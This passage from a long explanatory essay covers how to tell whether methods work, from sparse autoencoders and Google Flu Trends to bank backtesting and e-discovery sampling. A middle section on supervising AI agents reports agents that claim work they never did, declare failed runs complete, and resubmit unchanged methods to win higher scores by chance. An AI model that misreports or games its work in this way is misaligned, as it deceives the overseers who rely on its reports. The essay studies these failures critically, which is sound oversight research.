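*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

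Each *d* is a fixed pattern that the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. A common form of training minimises

(squared error of the approximation) + *λ* × (|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|).

The second term pushes most of the *f* values to zero, so only a few patterns describe any one piece of text. Researchers hope that each pattern will correspond to a recognisable feature, such as text about cakes. The number *λ* sets how much accuracy they give up for fewer patterns.

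An autoencoder can score well on this formula without being useful for anything else. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how networks work internally, had said that one of its two main goals was to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models. The team later tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a language model. The test requests differed from those in the training data.

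The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors. It multiplies each number in *x* by a weight and adds up the results, without using the autoencoder. A high total means the request is probably harmful. Researchers fit the weights to examples that people have labelled. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. Because of this result and other work at the time, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

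Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoders had at first looked promising for finding poor-quality data and spotting misleading correlations, but simple methods without them did about as well. This confirmation isn't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and the DeepMind report.

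*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that encouraging results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers worked harder on the baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform it. Their results had also become "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. A weak baseline can evidently mislead people who know the subject well, and people who hope a method works have little incentive to look for a stronger one.

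Researchers had reasons to keep using sparse autoencoders. A linear probe can only find something that researchers have already thought of and labelled, while an autoencoder may reveal a feature that nobody was looking for. Detecting harmful requests favours the probe because researchers already know what to label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, cites earlier work by Marks and colleagues that used autoencoder features to find and remove bias in classifiers, and a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which removing certain features was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from producing a particular kind of code when labelled data were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that each study examined a single example and that the baselines varied in rigour, but they don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

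Researchers were still using sparse autoencoders in 2026. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) applied them to a network that learns a simple task by trial and error. The autoencoders found some features that people could interpret, but also many "dead" ones that never became active. DuPlessie describes sparse autoencoders as working well on language models, although the DeepMind team had found them disappointing there a year earlier. Both judgements can be right, because finding features that people can interpret is a different test from detecting harmful requests. DeepMind's result is a good reason to use a probe to detect harmful requests, but a much weaker reason to stop exploring networks with autoencoders.

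### What the cases have in common

In all four cases, the developers had an early measure of success that was of some use but didn't directly show what users needed to know, which was harder to measure. Flu Trends had matched past flu seasons, Epic had results from a few sites, and the autoencoders could reproduce a network's internal numbers. Zillow could make an offer on a home long before it learned the resale price.

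Comparing outputs with outcomes exposed the problem in every case, but the outcomes weren't always slow to arrive. Zillow had to wait for its homes to sell, while the CDC published its flu figures within a couple of weeks. The long delay with Flu Trends came about because Google reviewed the model at the end of each season and its engineers looked at errors in percentage points, which made the large relative error of early 2012 seem small.

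Outsiders noticed the problems in some cases and insiders in others. Winstein, a student, spotted the worst errors in Flu Trends, and hospital researchers tested Epic's model, but DeepMind's own team reported evidence against a technique in which it had invested. To check a method, outsiders need access to both its outputs and the outcomes. Winstein could compare two public series of figures, and hospitals could check Epic's scores against their own records, but nobody outside Zillow could make a similar comparison for its offers.

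People seldom discarded the method completely. Other researchers kept using Google's search data, Epic replaced its model with another sepsis model, and DeepMind changed its priorities while others continued the work. Even Zillow, which closed a business, did not show that its forecasts were worse than an alternative. "Did the method fail?" is therefore often too broad a question for a manager. Flu Trends was a poor substitute for official figures but a useful addition to them, and a manager who asked only whether it had failed could have stopped using it altogether.

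### Hindsight and missing cases

These four cases can't show how often people drop a bad method in time, or how often they wrongly drop a good one. If a manager investigates six months of bad results, keeps the model and turns out to be right, newspapers have no reason to report it, and the manager probably won't write about it either.

Selective publication can badly distort the lessons people draw from case histories. After his bad half-year, the chair company's manager had reason to put the chance of drift at about one in four. Among 1,000 managers in his position, then, about 250 would have a model that had got worse and 750 would have a healthy one. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second appeared in published case histories, there would be 50 stories of failure and 15 of recovery. Someone who read them all would conclude that a run of bad months means a broken model 77% of the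 time, when the true figure is 25%.

Published research may have the opposite bias, because people who develop a technique tend to publish its successes. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that few negative results about sparse autoencoders had appeared before theirs. A person deciding whether to replace a method could therefore judge it too harshly from the news and too favourably from journals.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The count of 100 overestimates in 108 weeks starts in August 2011, when the long run of overestimates began, and nobody looking at the figures that autumn could have known it would continue. Errors tended to persist from one week to the next, which makes a long run less surprising.

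In February 2013, while Google Flu Trends was making its worst errors, Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* reported that few researchers doubted the model would recover once Google refined it. The head of flu surveillance at the CDC said that she looked at it all the time, along with other sources. Their confidence was reasonable, since Google had fixed the model after 2009 and it had then performed well for several years.

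The 2012–13 season, which settled the model's reputation, was unusual. In Kandula and Shaman's regional and national figures, the average squared error was 5.8 that season, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in each of the other five seasons they list. Someone who had judged the model by any one of those other seasons would have thought much better of it. The 2012–13 errors still count against the model, because a flu monitor matters most in severe seasons.

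Explanations can also change after the outcome. Zillow's changed from a renovation backlog to unpredictable prices in about two weeks. Both may have been true, and the company may have learned more in between, but someone who read only the later statement would think that forecasting had been the obvious problem from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot* says that Google's model "died of embarrassment", a motive that isn't in Google's announcement. The article covers newer work by Google researchers, who again estimate flu from searches and report results as good as or better than those of existing, more complex methods.

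## People supervising AI agents that carry out whole analyses

In those four cases, people knew which method they had chosen. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, can now choose the method, write and run the code, and report the result. The person who asked for the analysis may not know which choices the agent made or whether they were good.

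### Twenty choices behind one answer

Suppose the chair company's manager asks an agent whether last spring's discount increased sales. The agent makes all the choices on which human analysts might differ, and may try several models before reporting one to him in two paragraphs and a graph.

If the analysis involves 20 choices and the agent makes each one soundly 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 will be sound only about 36% of the time. Many poor choices won't change the answer, but the manager can't tell which ones matter without knowing what the agent chose. If exactly one choice is bad and he has time to check five at random, he has a one in four chance of finding it.

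An agent's own report is weak evidence that its analysis succeeded. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that 641 of 849 failed runs in Claude Code, a tool for running agents, ended with a message saying the work was complete. If half of all runs succeed and every successful run also ends with that message, seeing it raises the chance of success only from 50% to 57%.

An agent's report can also describe work that the agent never did. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had proposed. None of the 135 results met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. A reader who has only the finished paper can't compare it with those records. One failed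 item was enough to fail the whole check. An AI judge running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did the grading, and the agent with the best integrity record (11 passes out of 15) ran on the same model. Its reports may have been more truthful than the others, or the grading may have been biased towards work from the same model.

### How developers decide what to check

Software developers have more experience of supervising agents than most people. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most had programmed for at least seven years, 12 used agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers didn't watch anyone work, so the findings are developers' own accounts of what they did with the agents of mid-2025.

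Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of files the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with it and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched it work, probably because small tasks finished quickly. One developer found that redirecting an agent halfway through didn't help, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

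Developers talked most about reviewing the finished code. One developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Reviewing was slow because they hadn't written the code themselves. They felt they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed other parts.

To save time, they relied on four shortcuts:

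- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and the agent's stated reasons for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed.

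Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations. That may be true for small programming tasks, but the shortcuts suit data analysis less well. A test can show that the code computes an average correctly, but not that the manager needed an average. A plan might include the step "remove unusual months" without showing that the agent removed every month with a promotion. Agreement between two agents is also weak evidence, because agents running on one model often chose the same method in the studies of many analysts.

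Visible failures make supervision easier. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants often missed hidden defects but readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed. The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they checked less after a run of good results, and one started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. An unsuitable statistical method rarely gives such a clear signal, because the code runs and produces a plausible number.

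### The argument that agents weaken their supervisors

Those interviews raise the question of whether people get worse at supervising agents the longer they do it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that they do. It is a position paper based on existing research and reports no new experiment.

A person supervising an AI agent has to follow its plan, judge each step as an expert would, and foresee the step's consequences, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. People who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. The agent also does the work that used to keep supervisors' skills fresh, a problem Bainbridge described earlier in plant operators.

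Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions to get more of it. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, this training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careful review even less likely.

The evidence is uneven. The developers' shortcuts support the claim that people don't examine everything, but Passi worked on both papers, so the support isn't independent. The claim that skills fade rests largely on research into other kinds of automation and on people's own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is far from showing that an experienced analyst becomes worse at catching an agent's errors. They call the training loop a potential one, and although it is a reasonable worry, nobody has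 shown that it happens.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They partly accept another objection, that better displays would solve the problem, but doubt that displays are enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) supports this doubt. The researchers built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

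Many of the paper's remedies therefore concern how organisations arrange the work. Supervisors would regularly do the task without AI, take turns supervising, and face planted errors that test whether they are still paying attention. Whoever approves the work would not benefit from its approval.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that supervisors who know a subject thoroughly can judge an agent's whole analysis. They took research questions from two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. To produce its own paper on each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers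 as they would conference submissions.

One project was meant to produce an alarm that would warn when a model's accuracy had fallen on new data, before anyone knew the right answers. The other was meant to test whether researchers could measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights.

The alarm paper scored 1 (strong reject) and the personality paper 2 (reject) on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical faults themselves. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. A reviewer who checked only whether the code ran and the results were reported honestly would have had little reason to object.

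The table gives the main objections and an assessment of what a reviewer needed to know to raise them.

| Paper | Objection | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A few failed signals don't show that no signal can work | Basic scientific reasoning |
| Alarm | The proposed test did much worse on real data than on artificial data | Ability to read the results |
| Alarm | The proposed test largely copied published methods | Close knowledge of the field |
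| Personality | The agent picked the traits by hand, without a principled reason | Basic scientific reasoning |
| Personality | It trained a model on words typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting such words | Some knowledge of measurement |
| Personality | Its small training sets probably explain why it failed to produce harmful behaviour | Experience with such experiments |
| Both | The writing was dense and hard to follow | None |

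AI reviewers that the agents consulted had already raised many of these objections, including the unjustified leap in the alarm paper and the hand-picked traits. But the reviewers listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The experts' knowledge was most useful for recognising what was already known, explaining why an experiment had failed, and deciding which faults were fatal. The alarm paper's reviewer knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tested don't work. He accepted that result but rejected the paper because it claimed that no such signal could work.

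Some of the worst decisions were visible only in the logs. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The alarm agent tried six approaches, abandoned all of them within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper about why such alarms fail. Someone reading only the finished paper might think its conclusion came from a long search.

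Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A rerun of the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems. Lee and colleagues tested newer models and also found none that met the scientists' standard, though they used an AI to do the grading.

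### Automated researchers with measurable targets

Opus 4.8 did much better in a project where the agents could measure their progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents developed at Anthropic that looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, including sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours.

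1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing a new method. It couldn't change this paper after seeing the result.
2. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions for training. Another checked that the code matched the paper.
3. The agent trained the model for about half an hour.
4. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The agent saw the scores but not the questions.

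The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. A method that achieved 40% on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20%, compared with 25% for an ordinary average. A method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks would score zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on only the easiest one. The program also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

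People designed these rules and chose the benchmarks, but software did most of the checking. The monitors that approved the code ran on Opus 4.8, like the agents, so they may have missed some of the same problems the agents did. A later AI check of all 1,601 attempts found 39 that broke the rules, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

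The best score from an honest search can also be too high by chance. The agents' best method for each behaviour was chosen from roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest would on average be about five points too high. The researchers therefore kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten behaviours, the method with the best score beat the untreated model on that benchmark.

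They then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods and tested their choices in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Models treated with the chosen methods did better than untreated models in almost every comparison.

As a human baseline, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score, and they could do this repeatedly.

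The same model therefore failed at open-ended research but succeeded at improving a score. The standards were different, since a method can beat an untreated model without being worth a conference paper. The agents in this project also learned after every attempt whether they had made progress, while those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues got written criticism and had to work out what to do about it.

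### When a score is enough

One developer in the interview study thought that people could stop reading an agent's code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Anthropic's project comes close to this. It suggests that a reviewer can rely on a score if it measures what the user wants, the agent can't see or alter the test data, and the final test uses data that played no part in choosing the method.

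The chair company could meet these conditions for one-month sales forecasts. The manager could keep the latest year of sales where the agent can't reach it, run the agent's finished model on those months once, and compare its errors with those of the seasonal naive forecast. He could then see whether the model beat the baseline without understanding how it worked. But he would learn little about the model's five-month forecasts for timber, or about demand in months when the warehouse ran out of stock.

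Even a carefully designed score leaves things out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could produce compelling work on research tasks that are hard to supervise, with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People would then be confident in a wrong conclusion. The question about the discount carries this risk on a small scale, because nobody can score the answer.

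Without a trustworthy score, someone has to redo at least part of an important analysis. Often it's enough to recalculate the main result from the raw data, rerun the analysis with one disputed choice changed, and confirm in the logs that the agent ran the experiments it describes. If a reasonable alternative choice changes the result, or nobody can reconstruct the agent's choices, the manager needs an independent analysis. He should be particularly wary of a negative result, since a weak test can easily miss a real effect. If an agent concludes that the discount had no effect, he should ask how small an effect its method could have detected.

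The experts who reviewed the two papers had already spent months on the same questions, so in a sense they had redone the work. This made them excellent judges, but a company can't normally get reviewers like that, because it wouldn't need the agent if its analysts had already answered the question.

### What review costs

An agent saves time only if reviewing its work takes less time than it saves. Suppose an analysis takes a person *D* hours and reviewing the agent's version takes *R* hours. A share *p* of the agent's analyses are good enough to use, and the person does the rest from scratch. The average time per analysis is

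*R* + (1 − *p*)*D*,

which is less than *D* only if *R* < *pD*. If the analysis would take 20 hours and 60% of the agent's versions are usable, a five-hour review reduces the average to 13 hours. If only 20% are usable, the average rises to 21 hours and the company would do better without the agent.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every bad analysis. It leaves out the consequences of the errors she misses, so it makes a quick skim look better than it is. It also assumes that she reviews each analysis only once. The alarm agent's work went through ten rounds of AI review and was never accepted. At five hours a round, a human reviewer would have spent 50 hours on a task that she could have done herself in 20.

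Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because a thorough expert review takes days. Lee and colleagues reviewed papers much faster by using an AI judge. Their agents took an average of about 14 hours to produce each paper, and the judge took about 28 minutes to grade it. But ten scientists had first specified what each follow-up had to show and made 112 edits to the AI-drafted instructions and marking criteria. That effort is easier to justify when nine agents will attempt the same problem than when a company has a single question.

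Anthropic's agents cost about $4 an hour each in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, roughly as much as one researcher working for six and a half hours. These agent costs don't include the computers used for training or the time people spent choosing and validating the benchmarks.

Agents that are about equally accurate can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Over 1,000 tasks, that is 96 more reviews, or 48 hours of work at half an hour each. One likely reason for such a gap is that some systems better indicate which of their answers are doubtful, so reviewers spend less time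 checking correct ones.

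## Tests that set in advance when a method must be reviewed

A company can't redo every analysis, so it has to decide which methods to review and when. People often rely on their impression of how well a method is working, which can be badly wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers searched a document collection by keyword. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they found only about 20%.

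People can instead agree, before anyone uses the method, which result will trigger a review. The supervisor who raised an alarm at three errors in ten cases was following a rule like this. The chair company's manager could have decided in January to review the sales model if it did worse than the baseline in at least five of the next six months. With the success rates assumed earlier, a healthy model would trigger a review about 4% of the time, and a model damaged by drift about 23% of the time. The rule would miss most damaged models, but it would stop him from deciding in July that four bad months were enough for a review.

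### Counting a bank's bad days

Banks must hold capital to absorb trading losses, and some use their own models to calculate how much. A model that underestimates losses saves the bank money, so regulators want evidence that the model works. The main test comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of an international standard that countries write into their laws.

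Each day, the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, that day counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (formerly yellow), and ten or more in the red zone.

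If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions from an accurate model is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time through bad luck alone. A model with true coverage of 98%, meaning that losses exceed its figure on 2% of days, has a 43.9% chance of staying green.

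The table uses probabilities from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A small difference in a model's coverage can make a large difference in capital. If losses follow a bell curve, the figure from a model that covers losses on 97% of days would have to rise by nearly 25% to cover 99% of days, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Application guidance*, an older version of the rules.

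No single cutoff reliably separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. If supervisors rejected every model with seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject only 1.4% of accurate models but accept 76.4% of inaccurate models with 98% coverage. The Committee therefore uses three zones.

More years of data make a 98% model easier to detect, because it has only about a 19% chance of staying green in two separate years. But an accurate model has a 43% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in five separate years, so one amber result is weak evidence against a model with a long good record.

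### What each colour leads to

The supervisor multiplies the model's capital requirement by a number that depends on the zone. This multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 for five exceptions to 1.92 for nine, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. An individual trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must stop using the model to calculate its capital and use a standard formula instead.

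Countries have been slow to adopt this version of the standard. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the EU will apply its new market-risk rules from January 2027, while the United States was still consulting on its own rules in the spring of 2026. The Bank of England plans to introduce its rules for internal models in January 2028.

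The amber zone leaves room for judgement because both accurate and inaccurate models often end up there. Five exceptions are 2.7 times as likely from a 98% model as from an accurate one, whereas nine are 44 times as likely. The older guidance tells supervisors to presume that a bank in this zone should hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. It lists four kinds of explanation for an exception:

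- The bank made a basic mistake, such as misreporting the positions of an overseas office.
- The model measured some risks too crudely.
- The bank was unlucky, or markets moved in an unusual way.
- The bank lost money on trades it made after the model had calculated its figure.

The penalty should apply if the bank made a basic mistake, but a burst of volatility that nearly every model would have missed doesn't show that the bank's model needs redesigning. The supervisor can also consider how far losses exceeded the model's figure. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the bank, which has the records and would otherwise have little reason to look for faults. Having to document and explain every exception makes it harder for a bank to blame bad luck, because the supervisor can see whether it gives the same excuse each time.

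Supervisors have much less discretion in the red zone. The older Basel guidance accepts that a sudden change in markets could by itself cause ten exceptions. The days then aren't independent, and the calculation above overstates the evidence. But the guidance limits this excuse to extraordinary circumstances.

### Estimating what a search missed

Lawyers face a harder version of the problem, because they don't learn the right answers as time passes. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company may have millions to search. Software sorts them, and nobody reads most of the ones it rejects. Lawyers can check the rejected documents with an elusion test, by reading a random sample of them. Elusion is the share of rejected documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found.

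Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents. An early sample suggests that 2% of them, or 10,000, are relevant. The software marks 8,500 as relevant and rejects the other 491,500.

1. Reviewers read 1,500 of the rejected documents and find 10 relevant ones. Elusion is 10/1,500, or 0.67%, with a 95% range of about 0.35% to 1.2%.
2. Applied to the whole rejected pile, this gives about 3,290 missed documents, with a range of 1,720 to 5,900.
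3. Recall is (10,000 − 3,290)/10,000, or 67%, with a range of 41% to 83%.

Someone told only that elusion was 0.67% might wrongly conclude that the search had found 99.3% of the relevant documents. The range for recall is wide because the estimate depends on only ten documents. The true uncertainty is even greater because the calculation treats the 10,000 as exact, although it also comes from a sample.

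A team could avoid using the 10,000 by counting all 8,500 marked documents as found. Recall would then be 8,500/(8,500 + 3,290), or 72%, but this is too high if some of the marked documents aren't relevant. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the rejected pile can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the other documents too.

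### What courts accept, and what language models change

American courts have accepted sampling as evidence that a search was adequate, but they haven't set a general pass mark. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first decision to approve machine learning for such searches, the court relied on the planned quality checks. A 2018 order in a price-fixing case about chicken set out a full testing procedure that lawyers often cite as a model, according to eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025). In a 2024 case against Uber, the court required the company to disclose its recall but declined to set a minimum. By April 2025, both sides in a case about insulin prices had agreed that the software needed testing and disputed only which documents the test should cover.

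Ahmadia and colleagues think a fixed target such as 75% or 80% is a mistake, because a major patent case may justify a more thorough search than a routine employment dispute. They advise each legal team to write down its own criteria before the review begins. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software, so their optimism about language models deserves some caution.

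Older software learned from documents that lawyers had already labelled. With a language model, lawyers write a prompt that describes what they're looking for, which lets them test the method before paying for a full review:

1. Lawyers try the prompt on a small set of documents and revise it.
2. Other people, who haven't seen the model's answers, label a random sample of about 1,000 documents. If the model's results don't meet the agreed criteria, the lawyers return to the first step.
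3. The team runs the prompt on the whole collection and takes another sample at the end.

A change to the prompt, the model or the collection may call for a new test even without a bad score, since a supplier could update a model that had passed. But the team can learn little from a sample of 1,000 documents when relevant ones are rare. If 2% were relevant, the sample would contain about 20 of them. If the model found 16 of those, estimated recall would be 80%, but true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

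The people who label the sample also need to work independently of the software. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) points out that recall estimates are valid only under this condition, which lawyers seldom meet in litigation. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that labellers first work without seeing the software's answers, then make a second pass in which they see where they disagreed with it and may change their labels. The second pass may correct mistakes, but people judging heart sounds gave up right answers after seeing a machine's advice, so a team would do well to report recall from both passes.

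Researchers who use language models to find studies for scientific reviews face the same problem. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends testing a model on a random sample, with a range of uncertainty for the results, before deciding whether to use it on the rest. It notes that 18 models tested on three reviews consistently excluded relevant studies by mistake.

### Watching for drift with a rival alongside

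A test before use can't detect drift that begins afterwards, so someone has to keep scoring the method. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' comparison of Epic's sepsis models had the records to do this. In Michigan, at the threshold described earlier, the new version would have flagged roughly 1,500 patients a month, 13% of whom developed sepsis.

Suppose the hospital had agreed to review the model after any month in which that share fell below 11%. If nothing had changed, chance alone would trigger a review in about 1% of months. If the true share had fallen to 10%, the rule would trigger a review in about 89% of months. Over a year of monthly checks, a 1% false-alarm rate gives an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. The hospital would also need a separate count of the patients with sepsis whom the model didn't flag.

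The share could fall because sepsis had become rarer that month, even if the model had no fault. The hospitals kept scoring the same patients with Epic's old version, and comparing the two versions helps to distinguish these explanations. If both had become less accurate, the patients or the records had probably changed, but if only the new version had, a fault in it would be the likely cause. The comparison might still favour the version in use, because its alerts could prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study required for a case of sepsis.

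Two methods can also handle the same cases but do different jobs. In a study by the law firm Redgrave, a language-model tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents in a set of 45,004, compared with 64.4% for a machine-learning tool. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) shows that the gap came largely from how Redgrave counted. Redgrave counted the machine-learning tool's selections only if junior lawyers had also marked them as relevant, but it counted everything the language model selected.

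| Recall | Machine learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| As Redgrave reported it | 64.4% | 87.7% |
| Only documents the junior lawyers also marked relevant | 64% | 59.5% |
| All documents the tool selected | 97.2% | 88% |

The machine-learning tool had selected 34,409 documents, more than three-quarters of the set, which makes its 97.2% less impressive. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the two tools are comparable.

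The scores also depended on who judged relevance. An expert had labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so any method that required their approval could find only about two-thirds of those documents. Cormack and Grossman aren't neutral either, because they recommend other machine-learning methods from their own earlier papers.

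A fair comparison therefore needs an agreed task and judge as well as an agreed margin. The chair company could run a rival sales model for a year and agree to review its current one if the rival was closer in at least 10 of the 12 months. If the two models were equally good, this rule would trigger a review about 2% of the time. If the rival were closer in 70% of months over the long run, the rule would trigger a review only 25% of the time. Lowering the threshold to nine months would raise detection to 49% and false alarms to 7%. If switching models costs little, the manager should probably choose the lower threshold, since the result only starts a review.

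### Passing the test without doing the job

Once people know the threshold, they can look for ways to meet it without improving the method. A bank could hide a poor model by counting steady fee income in its trading results, because the extra income would reduce the number of exceptions. A legal team could add 500,000 plainly irrelevant documents to the collection in the earlier example. This would cut elusion from 0.67% to 0.33%, although the search would still have missed 3,290 relevant documents.

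Test designers can make such tricks harder. The Basel Committee requires banks to count exceptions twice, once using their actual results and once using the results they would have had if they had kept the previous day's positions. Both counts exclude fees. The higher count applies, and a day with missing data counts as an exception. These rules show that the Committee took gaming seriously, but not how often banks tried it. Lawyers can guard against such tricks by reporting recall, which doesn't improve when irrelevant documents are added.

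Repeated attempts make a poor prompt more likely to pass by chance. If it has a 20% chance of passing on a fresh random sample, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A team should therefore record every attempt and ideally confirm the prompt that passes on one more sample.

Another objection is that detecting rare failures requires very large samples. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A lawyer who finds nothing relevant in 300 rejected documents can say only that elusion is probably below 1%. In the earlier example, 1% of the rejected pile is 4,915 documents, almost half of all the relevant ones.

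The Basel Committee accepts that its test often can't tell good models from bad ones, but considers a clear framework, "though limited and imperfect", better than pure judgement. This is persuasive as long as nobody treats a green result as proof that the model is accurate. Testers can get more evidence by also counting less extreme losses. Trading desks have to test a second threshold, which losses should exceed on 2.5% of days if the model is accurate. This gives about six exceptions a year instead of two or three, though it is less informative about the largest losses.

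Even when nobody games the test, a method can pass and still fail its purpose. A bank with four exceptions is in the green zone whether it lost slightly more than expected on those days or enough to ruin it. A search with 90% recall may have missed the one email that would have decided the case. A better threshold wouldn't solve this, because both tests count every miss equally, so someone has to look at the misses. In a 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Walgreens, the court's worksheet for testing the search covered how important the missed documents were as well as how many there were.

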